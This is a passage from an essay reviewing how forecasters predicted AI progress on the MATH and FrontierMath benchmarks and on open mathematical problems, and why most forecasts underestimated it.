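Forecasters outside the XPT also underestimated progress on MATH. Those who made forecasts a year earlier missed by more than the XPT participants did, and one of the best-informed forecasters of 2022 gave almost the same number as the tournament's AI experts.

### Other forecasts of the same benchmark

In August 2021 Steinhardt's research group commissioned forecasts from Hypermind, a site that pays forecasters for accuracy. The forecasters expected the record on MATH to reach 12.7% by June 30, 2022, and thought a score above 20% extremely unlikely, according to the blog Planned Obsolescence. The record on that date was 50.3%, because Google announced Minerva that day. If Google had waited until July, the record would have been about 7%, and the forecast would have been slightly too high.

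Lack of effort doesn't explain the miss. Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good track record and a particular interest in AI, to forecast what the highest score would be in 2026. Minerva's score, reached four years before that date, was near their 75th percentile, so they had given AI only about a one in four chance of scoring that high by 2026.

AI researchers probably expected even less progress than the forecasters did. Steinhardt had found Hypermind's forecasts surprisingly high, especially the forecast of more than 50% accuracy for 2025. At least one person told his group that MATH was pointless because the problems were so far beyond what models could do.

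Steinhardt published his own forecasts in July 2022, after Minerva, and did much better:

| Forecaster | Year made | Target date | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind | 2021 | June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| Hypermind | 2021 | June 2025 | Over 50% | At least 97.3% |
| Steinhardt | 2022 | June 2023 | Slightly over 69.6% | 69.6% |
| Steinhardt | 2022 | 2024 | 80.7% | 94.8% |
| XPT's AI experts | 2022 | 2024 | 80% | 94.8% |

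The Metaculus crowd's forecast for 2023 was slightly higher than Steinhardt's. In August 2023, Steinhardt ranked everyone's forecasts on MATH and MMLU together. He put Metaculus and himself roughly level at the top, followed by the XPT's AI experts, its superforecasters and finally Hypermind.

That ranking has limits. Steinhardt made it a year before o1, so he could not compare the 2024 forecasts with the outcome. He compared them with the Metaculus crowd's latest forecast instead, which favors anyone who thinks like that crowd. He also ranked himself. Hypermind came last mainly because of MMLU, since its 2022 forecasters' range for MATH in 2023 included the actual result.

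o1's score of 94.8% allows a partial check of the forecasts for 2024. Steinhardt's 95th percentile was 97.5%, and the AI experts' was 95%. If the top half of each forecast follows a bell curve, Steinhardt gave about an 8% chance to a score at least that high, and the typical expert gave about 5%. His forecast still did better, but only because his range was wider. If it was for June 2024, like the others in his series, the right comparison is with Gemini's 91.1%, and he gave about a 15% chance to a score at least that high.

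### Slow early scores and new methods

In 2021 forecasters had little evidence except a few scores below 7%. Even a generous upward adjustment from those scores would have left a forecast far too low.

Hypermind's website may have made this worse. One person who forecast both there and in the XPT recalled that the site displayed the current record, and thought this pulled uninformed forecasters' predictions down. The site also limited how wide a forecast could be.

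A reader of Steinhardt's 2022 review suggested looking at how other benchmarks had fared after their release. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the record rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years. MATH took about three and a half years, so a forecaster who applied that rule in 2021 would have expected saturation too early, but the rule would still have been a useful check on a forecast of 12.7%.

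New methods explain much of why the 2021 forecasts were too low. Nobody had yet published a MATH score for a very large model that was trained on mathematical text, wrote out its steps and gave the most common of its answers. A trend line through GPT-2's scores therefore could not reflect the effect of that combination.

This excuse is weaker for the XPT's final forecasts, which were low mostly because participants expected too little from ideas that were already public. By October 2022 forecasters could read about all of these methods, and developers made a lot of progress by developing them further. Steinhardt had listed several possible improvements in July, including a better way to choose among answers than a majority vote. Gemini later used such a method to reach 91.1%, before o1 was released with its new kind of training.

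Steinhardt made a milder version of the same mistake. He assumed that only some of his listed improvements would happen, and could easily imagine them adding 14 points within a year. Most of them happened, and the record rose by 19 points. He had also forgotten that developers would train larger models on more data. His median was still about right because he had also looked at the overall pace of progress.

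XPT participants also underestimated how much developers would spend on training. According to Planned Obsolescence, the superforecasters and the experts both thought the most expensive training run in 2030 would cost only about $100 million to $180 million. For 2024, the superforecasters' median was $35 million and the experts' was $65 million. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, seems to have cost about $60 million. The experts had started with much higher forecasts for 2030, but debate with the other participants led them to lower those forecasts, which made them less accurate.

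### Why percentage points mislead

A move from 90% to 95% looks small, but it means that the system makes half as many mistakes. Odds show this better. To get the odds, divide the share of problems a system gets right by the share it gets wrong:

| Accuracy | Right answers for each wrong one | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 0.075 | |
| 50% | 1 | 13 times |
| 80% | 4 | 4 times |
| 95% | 19 | 4.75 times |

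Doubling the odds takes a score from 7% to 13%, from 50% to 67%, or from 90% to 95%. The same proportional increase in odds therefore looks small near 0% and 100% and large in the middle. A rise from 5% to 7% increases the odds by more than 40%, but someone watching the score may conclude that little is happening.

The XPT's AI experts predicted about two-thirds of the rise in MATH accuracy from Minerva to o1, measured in percentage points. They predicted only about half of the progress if it is measured in doublings of the odds of a correct answer, because they expected two doublings and there were slightly more than four.

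The choice of scale also affects the estimate by Hendrycks and colleagues that a model would need 10<sup>35</sup> parameters to reach 40%. GPT-2's odds of answering correctly rose by about 25% for each tenfold increase in size. Extending that trend, instead of the one in percentage points, gives about 10<sup>19</sup> parameters, which is 16 orders of magnitude lower but still far above Minerva's size.

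Extrapolating the odds is not reliable on its own either. If the odds had kept growing as fast as they did between GPT-2 and Minerva, the record would have reached about 89% by mid-2023, but it was 69.6%. Forecasters who expected progress to slow after Minerva were right, but they overestimated the slowdown.

### Did the participants know too little about AI?

Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part in the XPT, did not notice anyone there "with substantial expertise in machine learning", and found that many superforecasters saw recent progress as another round of hype. One of them thought it was a great mystery how an AI could understand cause and effect. McCluskey changed that person's mind by pointing to existing research, but rarely got others to look closely enough.

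This explanation fits the superforecasters' first forecasts, which most of them seem to have made without knowing about Minerva. It doesn't explain the AI experts' error. Steinhardt had just reviewed why earlier forecasts of MATH failed, yet his median for 2024 was less than a percentage point above the experts'. Knowing more about the field would probably not have moved the experts' median much, though it might have widened their range.

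The two forecasts may not be fully independent, because at least one XPT participant cited Steinhardt's blog and others may have read his numbers there. But even if the experts copied a well-informed forecaster, their median was as good as his forecast.

Steinhardt thinks effort mattered too. The AI researchers who had seemed pessimistic to him before 2022 had been giving their views in hallway chats, whereas the XPT's experts had to write down numbers and could win money if they were right.

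It is harder to judge whether the ranges were too narrow. Steinhardt believes that most novices underestimate how wide a 95% confidence interval has to be, but o1's score was just inside the experts' range. The 2021 Hypermind forecast was much more clearly too narrow, since it put almost no probability on scores above 20% when only a handful of attempts at the benchmark had been published.

### A forecast that came out right

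By the end of 2024, AI scores on MATH were close to the maximum, and forecasters had moved on to FrontierMath, a set of several hundred much harder problems written by mathematicians. About a quarter of the problems were at undergraduate level, half at graduate level and a quarter at research level. A computer can check the answers, as with MATH.

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast the best FrontierMath score at the end of that year. According to Epoch AI's review of the results, the median forecast was 40% and the best score was 40.7%.

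Some of this was luck. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the FrontierMath record jumped from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% below the final result among people who answered before the announcement and about 10% above it among those who answered afterward, so the overall median was between the two.

The jump resembled Minerva's, but this time forecasters who saw it overreacted slightly. Epoch AI's reviewer had also overreacted, writing in May 2025 that the score would clearly exceed 50% by the end of the year. One reason for the overreaction was that the 24% came from OpenAI's own testing. Epoch AI's highest measurement of o3 was 18.7%, so the true starting point was lower than it appeared.

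Still, the survey shows better forecasting than the earlier MATH contests. Participants could give 80% ranges, and 76.5% of those for FrontierMath contained the result, close to the 80% one would hope for. On the survey's other four benchmarks the errors went both ways:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine learning research tasks | 1.1 | 1.13 |
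| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing problems in real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity contests | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Using a computer | 60% | 72.6% |

The 421 participants mostly came through AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X, and half of them expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. They were therefore readier than most to forecast fast progress, so their results don't show that forecasters in general had learned. Even this group predicted only about half the revenue that leading AI companies had by the end of 2025.

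Within this group, the people who expected human-level AI soonest were no better than the rest at forecasting benchmark results, so believing in fast progress over decades doesn't by itself make someone good at forecasting the next twelve months.

### FRI's later panel

In June 2025, FRI started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of several hundred experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public. It avoids one weakness of the XPT by including many AI specialists. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert expected a FrontierMath score of 75% by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Only 23% of the experts expected a score of 90% or more.

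AI reached 94% in September 2026, according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). That was more than four years before the experts' target date.

AI beat the forecasts for the end of 2026 even sooner. Todd, a writer on AI who sat on the panel, had forecast 32% and recalls being more optimistic than most, so the typical forecast was probably lower. The record was already 40% at the end of 2025. LEAP's forecasts on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, were also too low. Todd forecast 23% for the end of 2026, well above the group averages, and AI reached 53% a year before then.

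Oddly, LEAP's panelists expected lower FrontierMath scores by the end of 2026 than AI Digest's participants had expected by the end of 2025. A likely reason is that scores seemed to have stalled. OpenAI had claimed about 24% in December 2024, and the best score on LEAP's list in September 2025 was 24.8%. These scores came from different testers, so comparing them hid some real improvement.

Todd gives two reasons for his own error. He wasn't sure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often made forecasts between the fast trend and the older, slower one. He also thought in percentage points and didn't appreciate that a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%.

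Some of the rise from 40% to 94% may come from corrections to the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) explains that a June 2026 update dealt with errors in 42% of the problems, and a model can't get credit for a correct answer if the answer key is wrong. It is therefore hard to say exactly how far off the 2030 forecasts were, but the forecasts for the end of 2026 were still too low, because AI had passed them on the old version.

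### Forecasts about unsolved problems

Longer-range forecasts about mathematics were much less accurate. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents a 2024 survey of people who had published at leading AI conferences. Todd reports that their median estimate for when AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each of these seven problems.

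LEAP's experts expected a shorter wait. In August and September 2025, their median forecast was a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium problem by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040 (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025). Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers.

The optimists pointed to AI's gold medals at the Mathematical Olympiad and to a team at Google DeepMind working on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. The pessimists replied that known techniques can solve Olympiad problems in an afternoon, while a Millennium problem can take a whole career. Several panelists noted that AI still solved fewer than 10% of the problems in Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath. Others observed that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven Millennium problems in 25 years.

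Some of the low forecasts reflected the prize's rules more than expectations about AI. The Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication before awarding a prize, so several panelists thought a "yes" by 2027 was almost impossible.

AI's first successes with open problems were modest. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes proofs that GPT-5.2 Pro found in January 2026 for several questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Most of the questions were easy by research standards, and one had already appeared in a 2012 Chinese team selection test.

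Harder results followed within months. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) lists old problems that people resolved with substantial help from AI, including one posed by Joram Lindenstrauss in 1964 and one by Erdős, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi in 1966. By autumn, *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) put AI's success rate on well-defined research problems at about 90%, based on Tier 4, the problem set on which low scores had made panelists doubtful a year earlier.

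In August 2026, Trefethen wrote in *Reflections on the Millennium Problems* that six of the seven were still open. In September, AI settled the versions of the Navier–Stokes problem in which an outside force drives the fluid. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) explains that most people who refer to the problem mean the versions without such a force, and that OpenAI will not claim the prize. The Clay Institute nevertheless said that the problem "has apparently been settled."

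Credit is also disputed. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had worked on the problem for about a year with AI agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. Buckmaster says OpenAI began its own attempt after hearing of their progress, while OpenAI says his prompts did not influence its work. The dispute matters little for LEAP's question, which counts substantial help from AI.

It matters more for a stricter Metaculus question, *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), which requires the AI to work independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. The median forecast from its 17 forecasters was December 2035.

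A median of 2054 was far too late, whichever wording is used. Todd notes that AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems by October. He had estimated a 7% chance of a solution to a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027. He had expected a larger gap between difficult problems with known answers and problems that need a new idea.

Such a gap did exist, but AI crossed it quickly. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) tested five models on 68 open problems, with a budget of $300 for each attempt. An early version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none. Two out of 68 is a low success rate, but at that rate a result worth publishing in a good journal costs about $10,000.

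### Short and long horizons

Forecasts of benchmark scores one year ahead have a mixed record. Steinhardt and Metaculus did well for 2023, as did AI Digest's participants for 2025, but Hypermind's forecasters missed badly over a similar period. Hypermind's forecasters had to predict a breakthrough. The good forecasts were all made soon after one, when people had already seen what the new methods could do, and no comparable surprise followed before the forecasts came due.

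Over a longer period, forecasters have to allow for several breakthroughs that nobody can describe yet, and small errors about the pace of progress add up. The wording of a question also affects the answers, and Sarma and colleagues report that it can shift a survey's estimate for human-level AI by 10 to 15 years. In one large survey, the median was 13 years earlier than it had been the year before. The 2054 estimate was probably just as unstable, although no plausible change of wording would have brought it down to 2026.

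Long-range forecasts that underestimate progress can also be proved wrong sooner than those that overestimate it. A forecast that AI will need until 2054 to do something can be proved wrong in 2026, but a forecast that AI will outdo people at everything by 2030 can't be proved wrong until 2030. So most of the long-range forecasts made since 2022 that are already known to be wrong are bound to have underestimated progress, even if many of the others turn out to have overestimated it.
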